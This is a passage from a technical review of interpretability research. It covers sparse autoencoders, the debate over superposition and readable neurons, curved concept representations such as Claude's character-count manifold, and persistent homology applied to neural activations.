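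The researchers trained autoencoders on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. One entry in a dictionary of 4,096 responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated this entry, rising to 98% at high activations. No single neuron did anything similar, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers held the entry at a high value, the model produced Arabic script. The autoencoder's training did not ensure this result, since it used only the activations and not their effects.

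The bigger advance was finding features without having to name them first. The same dictionary had three entries for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. One responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responded to those that encoded ordinary text. Researchers probably wouldn't have thought to train a probe for that feature.

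Dictionaries also gave researchers smaller parts for tracing circuits. The nodes of a circuit graph could be dictionary features instead of whole attention heads and layers, and the arrows could record how much each feature affects the next. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, such a graph can include a step for "Texas", which appears in neither the question nor the answer.

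### What dictionaries lose

A circuit made of dictionary features describes the reconstruction $\hat h$, so its usefulness depends on how well $\hat h$ can stand in for $h$. Bricken and colleagues compared how much the model's predictions worsened when they replaced the MLP's activations with reconstructions and when they deleted the MLP. Their 4,096-entry dictionary kept 79% of the MLP's contribution to prediction, and a 131,072-entry dictionary kept 94.5%.

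These percentages make the method look better than it is, because deleting a whole layer does so much damage that almost anything looks good beside it. Using a stricter comparison, Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq extrapolated this from general scaling curves, and Neel Nanda replied that the conversion is hard to get right. But the estimate covers only one autoencoder at one layer, and a circuit through several layers needs several autoencoders, whose errors can add up.

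Another anomaly is feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 entry in a dictionary of 512, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. A larger dictionary contained over a hundred entries that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts. They conjectured that an ideal set of very specific features exists and that small dictionaries summarise it. But the splits don't form a clean tree, because entries can merge as well as split in a larger dictionary. Splitting would look much the same if there were no ideal set and the autoencoder divided a continuous range of contexts as finely as its size allowed.

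Entries can also have gaps. The one for Arabic script did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but a different Arabic entry did. A researcher who used the first entry to detect Arabic script would miss some of it, in ways the entry's label doesn't mention.

The choice of random starting weights matters too. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on the same MLP of Llama 3 8B and changed only the starting weights. The runs had only about 30% of their features in common. Some features do recur, even across models: Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random start, and its dictionary had an Arabic entry whose activations correlated at 0.91 with the original. But if most of a dictionary changes from run to run, it can't be a list of the network's own parts. (Two further problems,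 how to choose between dictionaries and why networks with random weights also yield readable entries, belong to later sections on information theory and false discoveries.)

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

These drawbacks are worth accepting if neurons really are unreadable and superposition is the reason. The link between the two was weaker than it seemed, even in 2023. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition means a network linearly represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. For example, if two features in a layer of two neurons lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles and there are only as many features as dimensions.

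Bricken and colleagues accidentally found a less obvious way for neurons to become polysemantic. Hoping to prevent polysemanticity, they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

To see why, suppose a model has a single on-off neuron, and four equally common features, A to D, each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The second loss is lower, so training pushes the neuron toward firing for both features.

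So a polysemantic neuron is poor evidence of superposition. A dictionary might still be the best way to separate the concepts mixed in a neuron, but the argument for it then depends on whether neurons are as hard to interpret as they seem.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether circuits need dictionaries, using Llama 3.1 8B and a standard grammar task. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". The measure $m$ is the correct verb's score minus the incorrect verb's score.

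To test a circuit $C$, the researchers fixed everything outside it at its average activation. They then compared the result with the intact model $M$ and with a run in which they had fixed every node, written $\varnothing$:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A faithful circuit scores close to 1. The researchers also fixed the circuit and left the rest of the model running. The same ratio should then be close to 0. If it isn't, some other part of the model can also do the task.

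Earlier comparisons favoured dictionaries, but Arora and colleagues argue that they used the wrong numbers for the neurons. The comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, the sum of all the $a_i d_i$, and each coordinate mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. The activations $a_i$ are better candidates because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately. Using them made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

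That left a modest gap, which closed when the researchers replaced the usual method for ranking components by importance. With the new method, about 200 of the model's nearly 460,000 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests, and the circuits were as sparse as those made of dictionary features. Because the neuron circuits use the model's own activations, they have no reconstruction error.

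This removes one of the main practical arguments for dictionaries, but it doesn't show that the neurons are interpretable. A neuron could be one of the 200 that matter for verb agreement and also contribute to fifty unrelated tasks.

### Rereading the founding examples

The claim about readability came in October 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition, which Cammarata had helped produce. In 2019, while studying the image-recognition network InceptionV1, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car detector whose output appeared to spread into several neurons that detected dogs. They concluded that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons so that later layers could recover it.

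Superposition needs a readout of this kind. In the pentagon, the five features are useful only because a later step separates them. Cammarata now reports that nothing in InceptionV1 reads the combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

Cammarata also retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. In the retrained network, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes remained easy to interpret, though the smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car.

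The argument for superposition starts from the assumption that a network with too few neurons will combine unrelated concepts, but these networks combined related ones. In their case, having more concepts in the world than neurons in the network didn't by itself lead to arbitrary mixtures.

The main result for language models comes from Qwen3-32B, an openly available model with about 32 billion weights. In modern MLPs a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add or subtract its output vector, and Cammarata counts the two signs as separate "poles". In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. By comparison, the median neuron in the 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project Cammarata started at OpenAI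 that year counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. The models, tools and standards all changed between the earlier work and these audits, so the figures can't show how much of the improvement comes from the networks.

On this account, many neurons look polysemantic because of how they grew during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. To someone who saw the neuron only at the end of training, its inputs would look like an arbitrary mixture.

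### Predicting what neurons do

On November 10, Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such models have many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions. Another model used them to distinguish text that made a neuron fire from random text, with 95% accuracy, and to guess a neuron's activations token by token. Replacing a neuron's activations with these guesses undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron, at least where it fired strongly.

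The 73% is the more impressive result, because random text is a lenient comparison. The description "something about geography" would distinguish passages on Colorado from random text almost as well as "Colorado" would. For the 73%, the guesses had to predict when the activations occurred and how strong they were. Even so, Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

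In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the output toward "John" in response to both a question about a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and a question about the fourth Gospel, whose author is John. Judged only by these unrelated inputs, it is a textbook polysemantic neuron.

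Shone and Dunlap read these contributions with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a way to read out the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. The J-lens estimates how small changes in an activation affect what comes later, averaged over many positions in text. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

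Because of the words "at once", a neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative would pass this test. The result is still important because it suggests that much apparent polysemanticity came from looking at only one side of the neuron. The weekday arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B also has neurons that can look polysemantic. One that tracks a sum's remainder on division by 10 would fire for 4, 14 and 24, which seem unrelated until someone works out the rule.

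### What the replies dispute

The most common objection is that the numbers depend on the analyst's choices. Cammarata concedes that the share of single-job poles changes with how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be counted as one job or three. Cammarata thinks the exact score matters little and that why things share a neuron matters more. This is fair for research, but less so for a safety monitor, where the rare exceptions may matter most.

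*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability is most valuable when a model behaves unexpectedly, so descriptions should also be tested on unusual inputs, including gibberish, jailbreaks, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. The post reports no experiment, and neurons might do well on all of these. But success on ordinary text doesn't show that a description works in the cases that matter most for safety.

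inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, did run an experiment. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Model family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
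| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The model in Goodfire's study also has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left this expert untouched. By inneratom-ai's count, which includes the shared expert, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, compared with 7.8% in the original result.

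None of this contradicts the claim that most neurons have one main function, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. But a "sparse" explanation can still involve many neurons. The 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found account only for the choice between two forms of a verb. Accounting for the whole prediction of one token can take hundreds of thousands of neurons, and nobody can read that many descriptions, however clear each one is.

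So far, researchers have used neurons to explain only simple behaviours, such as verb agreement, recalling a fact, and finding a state's capital from the name of a city. Long chains of reasoning, or a decision to deceive a user, would be a much harder test. There is some evidence that neurons are useful in practice. The companion paper *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. As detectors of harmful text, neurons beat keyword search but usually do worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

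Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that networks are legible. The case for neurons doesn't depend on Goodfire alone, since Arora and colleagues work at Transluce and Stanford, and Shone and Dunlap did their research at Anthropic, where much of the work on dictionaries began. But the 90% figure comes only from Cammarata's audits, so it deserves less confidence than the results on circuits until someone else replicates them.

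### Superposition in the residual stream

Readable neurons don't rule out superposition everywhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not among the neurons. One reason is that the stream has a much greater need for compression. Another is that having superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. (How much a network can compute with overlapping features is partly a counting problem, which the section on combinatorics covers.)

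The sizes of real models support this view. Llama-3.1-8B has 112 times as many neurons as residual stream dimensions. Many of these neurons may write similar things to the stream, as several could all add "John". But if most have a distinct job, their output vectors can't all be at right angles, so the stream has to hold overlapping directions, and this superposition gets harder to avoid as the neurons get cleaner.

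If Linsefors is right, the original argument wrongly treated neurons and the residual stream as the same kind of space. Researchers could then start from the neurons when studying MLPs, but they would still need a dictionary or some other way to separate overlapping directions in the residual stream between layers.

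## Geometry: concepts as curves and surfaces

A sparse dictionary gives each concept a direction and a single number for its strength. This works well for a concept like Arabic script, which is either present or absent. It works less well for a year, a temperature or a position in a line of text, because these take many values in a fixed order. For such concepts, researchers look for curves and surfaces in activation space.

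A manifold is a shape that looks flat close up, such as a curve or the surface of a sphere. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it. Its extrinsic dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole shape. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, since one angle specifies any point, and extrinsic dimension 2. Curvature measures how quickly a curve changes direction along its length, so a small circle has higher curvature than a large one. The geodesic distance between two points is the length of the shortest path that stays on the manifold.

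If the seven weekdays are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, Monday is 0.87 from Tuesday in a straight line and 0.90 along the circle. Thursday is 1.95 from Monday in a straight line and 2.69 along the circle, exactly three times as far as Tuesday. Only the distance along the circle, called the geodesic distance, is proportional to the number of days between them.

Seven points are not strictly a manifold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) use the word for curved, low-dimensional structures that activations appear to lie on, and acknowledge that they do so partly by convention and partly in the hope that it fits.

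### Why a count needs a curve

The most detailed study of such a structure concerns line breaks. Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, and a language model that continues them has to predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, does this. In the paper's main example, the lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which takes ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. It has to compute this from tokens, which don't come with character counts.

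A model could store a count from 1 to 150 along a single direction, with each count one step further out. The vector for 150 would then be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers rescale their activations before each attention block and MLP, which removes most of the difference between one long vector and another.

The opposite solution gives every count its own axis. This takes 150 dimensions and puts all counts equally far apart, so 42 is as far from 43 as from 140. The model's estimate is typically off by about five characters, and with separate axes even a small error would look like a completely wrong count.

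A curve that twists through a few dimensions avoids both problems, because its points can all have similar lengths while nearby counts still get similar vectors. However, it creates some interference. Suppose 150 vectors form a ring in which each resembles only its neighbours. Projecting them into five dimensions as accurately as possible makes the similarity between two vectors drop below zero as they get further apart on the ring, then rise above it again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing and found it in Claude. It is the same sort of overlap as in the pentagon of five features in two dimensions.

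### From the count to the line break

The researchers replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. A linear probe on the residual stream after an early layer predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. When they averaged the activations for each count, the 150 averages traced a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. The probe's high score therefore doesn't show that a single direction represents the count, since a curve can advance steadily along one direction while turning in others, as a spiral staircase does.

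In a dictionary of 10 million features, ten features together covered this curve. One was active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65, with wider ranges at higher counts, and two were active at once for most counts. The sum of the ten features reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks, so the dictionary and the curve describe the same thing. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the dictionary's description carries a "complexity tax" because it breaks one simple object into many pieces with many interactions.

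Several attention heads build the curve together. Each important first-layer head writes almost along a straight line, but the sum of their outputs curves. Each head attends to the last line break for the first few tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens, and the switching point differs between heads. In effect, the heads estimate the character count by multiplying the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters and correcting for unusually long or short tokens. Second-layer heads make this estimate more precise.

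Next, the model compares the count with the line width, which it has stored on a similar curve at earlier line breaks. As a simplification, put count $i$ at the point $v_i = (\cos \omega i, \sin \omega i)$ on a circle and line width $k$ at $v_k$ on the same circle. If a head's QK matrix rotates this plane by the angle $\omega\varepsilon$, its attention score is

$$(R\,v_i)\cdot v_k = \cos\big(\omega(k - i - \varepsilon)\big),$$

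which is highest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the width of the line. On a single direction, the score would be a multiple of $i \times k$, which simply grows with the count and has no peak near the edge. The real curves twist through more dimensions, but the heads do rotate one against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

One such head doesn't separate 5 remaining characters from 17, because its outputs for the two are similar. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs separates all the values the model needs.

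Finally, the model must compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities nearly at right angles, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary drawn from the averages gave a newline case a higher score than a non-newline case 91% of the time.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve with interventions. Deleting the six-dimensional subspace harmed the model's predictions of line breaks much more than its other predictions. In the aluminum example, they subtracted the average vector for 42 characters and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only those six dimensions.

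The researchers also used their account to find a way to make the model err. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@" in records of code changes, where it marks a place to start counting. Inserting "@@" into the example's ordinary prose diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only a moderate effect. The account is less complete about how the model infers the line width from several uneven lines, or what it does when the next word consists of several tokens.

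### The curve in open models

Claude's weights are private, so outside researchers can't repeat the study on the same model. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the curve in open models instead, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters.

| Model | Correct line breaks | Best layer for a linear probe | $R^2$ of that probe | Variation in the top three dimensions |
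|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7%, depending on size | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

Models that break lines well generally have a smooth curve with the counts in order, while GPT-2's curve is less coherent. T-Tech suspects the training text explains the difference. Size is not the main reason, since Pythia-410m does far better than the largest GPT-2 despite having fewer weights. The curve is flatter than Claude's, and the count is easiest to read in later layers.

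This reproduces the curve but not the mechanism, because T-Tech made no interventions. Every line also had the same width, so the characters used and remaining always add up to about 150, and a probe for one is also a probe for the other.

### Steering along the curve

If a model stores a concept on a curve, adding a fixed steering vector will usually move the activation off the curve. To test whether this matters, Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages, and averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer. They reduced the averages to 64 dimensions and fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through them in order.

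They fitted a second curve to the model's behaviour. For each answer, they averaged the probabilities that the model gave to all the possible answers. To compare two such distributions $p$ and $q$, they used the Hellinger distance:

$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,\big\|\sqrt p - \sqrt q\,\big\|$$

The distance from complete certainty about Monday to complete certainty about Tuesday is 1, the maximum, and the distance to complete certainty about Thursday is also 1. Thursday is further from Monday than Tuesday is only when distance is measured by adding up small steps along the behaviour curve, through outputs that divide the probability between neighbouring days.

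The researchers correlated distances between answers in activation space with distances along the behaviour curve. They then steered from one answer to another, either along the activation curve or in a straight line, and measured how far the outputs strayed from the behaviour curve on the way:

| Task | Correlation, distances along the activation curve | Correlation, straight-line distances | Straying, steering along the curve | Straying, steering in a straight line |
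|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers supplied the order of the answers. If one placed a random point for each letter in 64 dimensions and drew a curve through them from A to Z, neighbouring points would be about equally far apart, so distance along the curve would closely follow distance in the alphabet. Distances along two such curves would be highly correlated even if the curves were unrelated.

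The steering results are harder to dismiss because the model itself produces the outputs. Steering along the curve moved probability from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Steering in a straight line made probability jump between days that aren't adjacent, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation, and sometimes made unrelated tokens more likely than any single day.

This happens because the midpoint of the straight line is the average of Monday and Thursday. If the days lay on a flat circle of radius 1, the midpoint would be only 0.22 from the centre, so it would be a weak signal for any day, although Tuesday and Wednesday would still be the closest. But the real curve bends through more than two dimensions. Tuesday and Wednesday have components that a mixture of Monday and Thursday lacks, so the mixture can resemble those two days more than the days between them.

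Straight segments joining consecutive days would pass through the same averages as the spline. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence for a path through the intermediate days than for any particular smooth curve.

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, choosing a path along the behaviour curve and searching for activations that would produce it, without requiring them to follow the activation curve. For weekdays, the resulting path of activations matched the activation curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker for ages, with an $R^2$ of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

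Another experiment fitted a surface instead of a curve. The prompt was a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid whose squares were named with arbitrary words, so the model could learn the layout only from the prompt. Steering along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the horizontal position and left the vertical position almost unchanged.

In all the language tasks, the concept was also the answer, so it was easy to see whether steering worked. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a task with a less direct output. They showed a small Llama model long lists of numbers drawn at random from a bell curve, and the model learned to predict numbers with the same mean and spread. When they steered the mean in a straight line from 300 towards 700, the predictions at the halfway point had the right mean, 500, but were far too spread out.

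Refusal or flattery would be a more useful target, but nobody knows what order their values come in. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, took a first step by steering two small models on traits such as power-seeking. They used curved paths learned from examples with and without each trait, and these consistently worked better than straight ones. They also report that geodesic distances between activations were often much longer than straight-line distances. However, their method adds length to geodesics wherever examples are scarce, so a high ratio of geodesic to straight-line distance doesn't necessarily indicate curvature.

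### Where the shapes come from

The training text itself can produce these curves, as Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, proved for word embedding models. Such a model learns one vector per word from how often words occur near each other. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together and $P_i$ is the probability of word $i$, the relevant quantity is approximately

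$$M_{ij} = \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}.$$

For months, this depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so January and March have about the same value as August and October. Mathematicians call this translation symmetry. It means that each row of the 12 × 12 table for the months is the row above shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any such table are waves. Because embedding models learn the leading eigenvectors, month $t$ gets the coordinates

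$$\Big(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi t}{12},\; a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi t}{12},\; a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi t}{12},\; a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi t}{12},\;\dots\Big),$$

up to a constant factor. The amplitudes $a_1, a_2, \dots$ get smaller as the waves get faster. The first pair of coordinates is a circle, and the later pairs add ripples to it. Years don't repeat, so they form an open curve.

The waves also explain why linear probes work so well on curves. A weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight ramp, so a linear probe can recover a year or a latitude, with an error that shrinks as the number of waves grows. Something similar presumably explains the $R^2$ of 0.985 for character counts.

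When Karkada and colleagues removed all the information about how often months co-occur in Wikipedia, the months (excluding the ambiguous "May") still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" carry enough information about the season to recover that order.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends this explanation to other symmetries. It derives the circle of fifths for learned vectors of musical chords from the symmetry between major and minor triads.

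The proofs don't cover transformers, although the shapes they predict match those in large language models well. They also can't explain the 5 × 5 grid, whose layout was never in the training text. But they do imply that a circle alone doesn't prove a model computes with it. A table of word vectors has the month circle even though it computes nothing. A language model could likewise learn the circle from its training text and do calendar arithmetic another way, as Llama-3.1-8B appears to.

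### Is a curve still linear?

Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can reply that none of this contradicts it. Claude's counting curve lies in a six-dimensional linear subspace, linear probes can read it, and the attention heads rotate it with matrices. Gurnee and colleagues describe the curve as a multidimensional feature and an ordinary dictionary feature as the simplest case of one.

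Bhalla and colleagues make the relationship precise. In their model, an activation is a sum of a few points, each from a different manifold:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

If every manifold $\mathcal{M}_i$ is a ray from the origin, this is the usual linear hypothesis. In the broader version, concepts still combine by addition, but each one no longer has to have a single direction.

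Sarfati and colleagues also used linear probes, training one for each value of the mean from 300 to 700. Neighbouring probes pointed in similar directions, and they could estimate a missing probe from those on either side. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 got steadily worse at separating higher values. They conclude that the model represents the mean linearly as a "field" of probes, even though no single direction works across the whole range.

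The objection is correct about addition, and it explains why so many linear tools still work on curved concepts. But it needs a limit on the number of dimensions, because any 150 points fit into some subspace of at most 150 dimensions. The counts fit into six dimensions out of thousands, which is a real finding. The objection also doesn't show that steering with one fixed vector would work, because most points in the six-dimensional subspace don't correspond to any count, and the subspace alone doesn't determine which ones do.

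### Finding curves without labels

A more practical problem is that researchers have to know what to look for. To average the activations for each count, Gurnee and colleagues had to know that the model was counting characters. They acknowledge that the approach is straightforward for known continuous variables but difficult for complex concepts. They began with only probes and interventions and made little progress because they were probing for the wrong quantities, then used dictionary features to find the right ones. Wurgaft and colleagues likewise needed to know the order of the answers, and they call an unsupervised method an important next step.

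Dictionaries could provide one if the entries for each curve were easy to group. Bhalla and colleagues describe two simple cases, one in which a few entries span the curve's whole subspace and one in which each entry covers its own stretch of the curve. They trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and mostly found a mixture, with many redundant entries per curve. Among the entries for calendar years, some followed the decade and others the last digit. There are many equally good ways to divide a curve, which may be one reason dictionaries differ so much between training runs.

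To reassemble the pieces, Bhalla and colleagues looked for entries that are active together more or less often than their individual frequencies would predict. This recovered known groups for temperature and colour, and found a new one for imprecision in scientific measurements. They nevertheless call the method unreliable, because many entries respond to more than one thing.

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, changed the dictionary instead. An entry in an ordinary sparse autoencoder responds to one weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. An entry in a bilinear autoencoder responds to a weighted sum of squares:

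$$z = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(v_j \cdot x)^2$$

For two perpendicular directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ of length 1 with equal weights, $z = (v_1 \cdot x)^2 + (v_2 \cdot x)^2$, which is constant on any circle around the origin in their plane. A single entry can therefore represent a whole circle, and three directions are enough for a sphere. Training determines which directions to group, so nobody has to supply labels or an order.

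In a small Qwen 3.5 model, five dimensions captured most of the structure in most entries. One entry responded to years, and another placed uses of "drug" among coffee, smoking and alcohol. Individual entries agreed only 15–50% between autoencoders with different pressure towards sparsity, but the overall subspace agreed more than 90% at similar settings.

These entries only identify where a shape might be. Since $z$ has the same value all around a circle, it doesn't indicate where on the circle an activation lies. To find that, a researcher has to project the activations onto the entry's directions, look at the result and work out what the position means. Some entries contain separate clusters rather than a curve. Dooms and colleagues have not yet intervened on any of these shapes, so it is unclear which of them Qwen uses.

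## Topology: loops, holes and connected pieces

Topology is the study of properties that a shape keeps when it bends or stretches without tearing or having parts glued together. These properties include the numbers of separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows, but not distance, angle or curvature. The curve on which Claude 3.5 Haiku represents its character count twists through six dimensions, but it is topologically the same as a straight line segment. The circle of months is topologically different from both, because a segment can't become a circle unless its ends are glued together.

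Topology can't detect much of what geometry measures, but it doesn't require coordinates. We can therefore ask whether two networks' representations each contain a loop, even though the networks share no axes and often differ in their number of dimensions.

### Counting holes at every distance

Betti numbers count the holes of each kind. $\beta_0$ is the number of connected pieces, $\beta_1$ the number of independent loops and $\beta_2$ the number of hollows.

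| Shape | $\beta_0$ | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate solid balls | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hollow sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The two loops of the torus run around the ring and around the tube.

Recorded activations are a set of points, so each point is a separate piece and there are no loops. The Vietoris-Rips construction builds a shape from them by joining every two points at most a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ apart. It fills in a triangle whenever all three of its sides are present, and does the same for tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional relatives. Persistent homology repeats this for every $\varepsilon$ and finds the range of distances over which each piece, loop or hollow lasts. A barcode draws each range as a horizontal bar.

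The idealised week from the section on geometry has seven points evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Points $k$ steps apart are at distance $2\sin(\pi k/7)$, so the only distances between distinct points are 0.868, 1.564 and 1.950.

| $\varepsilon$ reaches | New connections | Pieces | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 7 | 0 |
| 0.868 | neighbouring days | 1 | 1 |
| 1.564 | days two steps apart | 1 | 1 |
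| 1.950 | every remaining pair | 1 | 0 |

At 1.564, seven triangles fill in, each covering three consecutive days, but the middle stays open. To close the hole, a triangle has to go all the way around the loop, which takes seven steps, and three sides of at most two steps cover only six. At 1.950, sides can span three steps, and the loop vanishes. Its bar is 1.082 long.

The construction partly answers the objection that the days form a loop only if someone chooses to connect neighbours, because it connects points by a fixed rule and applies that rule at every distance. But the rule doesn't use the days' calendar order, so the barcode would be the same if the days sat around the circle in a scrambled order.

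### Why a long bar counts as signal

The reason to trust long bars is a stability theorem. If no distance between two points changes by more than $\delta$, neither end of a bar moves by more than $\delta$, so a bar longer than $2\delta$ can't disappear. In the example, every day's point could move by up to 0.27 in any direction and the loop would still be there. The theorem implies that noise could have produced the short bars, but not that it did.

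Missing points disrupt the loop more. Without Sunday, the loop appears only at a distance of 1.564, and its bar shrinks from 1.082 to 0.386. Without Saturday and Sunday, no loop ever appears, because the connection that would close the ring appears at the same distance as the triangles that fill it.

Noise can also create loops. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) reports about 238 loops in unstructured random points that matched its language-model data in number and dimension. A loop count therefore means little without a comparison to data that shouldn't have any loops.

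### A torus in the rat brain

The best-known success of this method is in neuroscience, in the study of grid cells. Each of these neurons fires whenever a rat is at one of many locations arranged in a hexagonal pattern. The pattern repeats in two directions, so when the rat walks far enough in either one, the cells return to the same joint activity, much as a character in some video games leaves the screen on the right and reappears on the left. A space that wraps around in two directions is a torus. The continuous attractor network, one theory of how grid cells are wired, predicted that their joint activity would stay on a torus wherever the rat was.

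Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, tested this with recordings from three rats. They analysed six groups of 65 to 149 grid cells, reduced each group's activity to six dimensions and computed barcodes. While the rats explored an open box, all six groups had the four long bars of a torus, one for its single piece, two for its loops and one for its hollow. Each was longer than any bar from 1,000 shuffled versions of the data, made by shifting the cells' spike times. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* later found the torus in mice running on a wheel.

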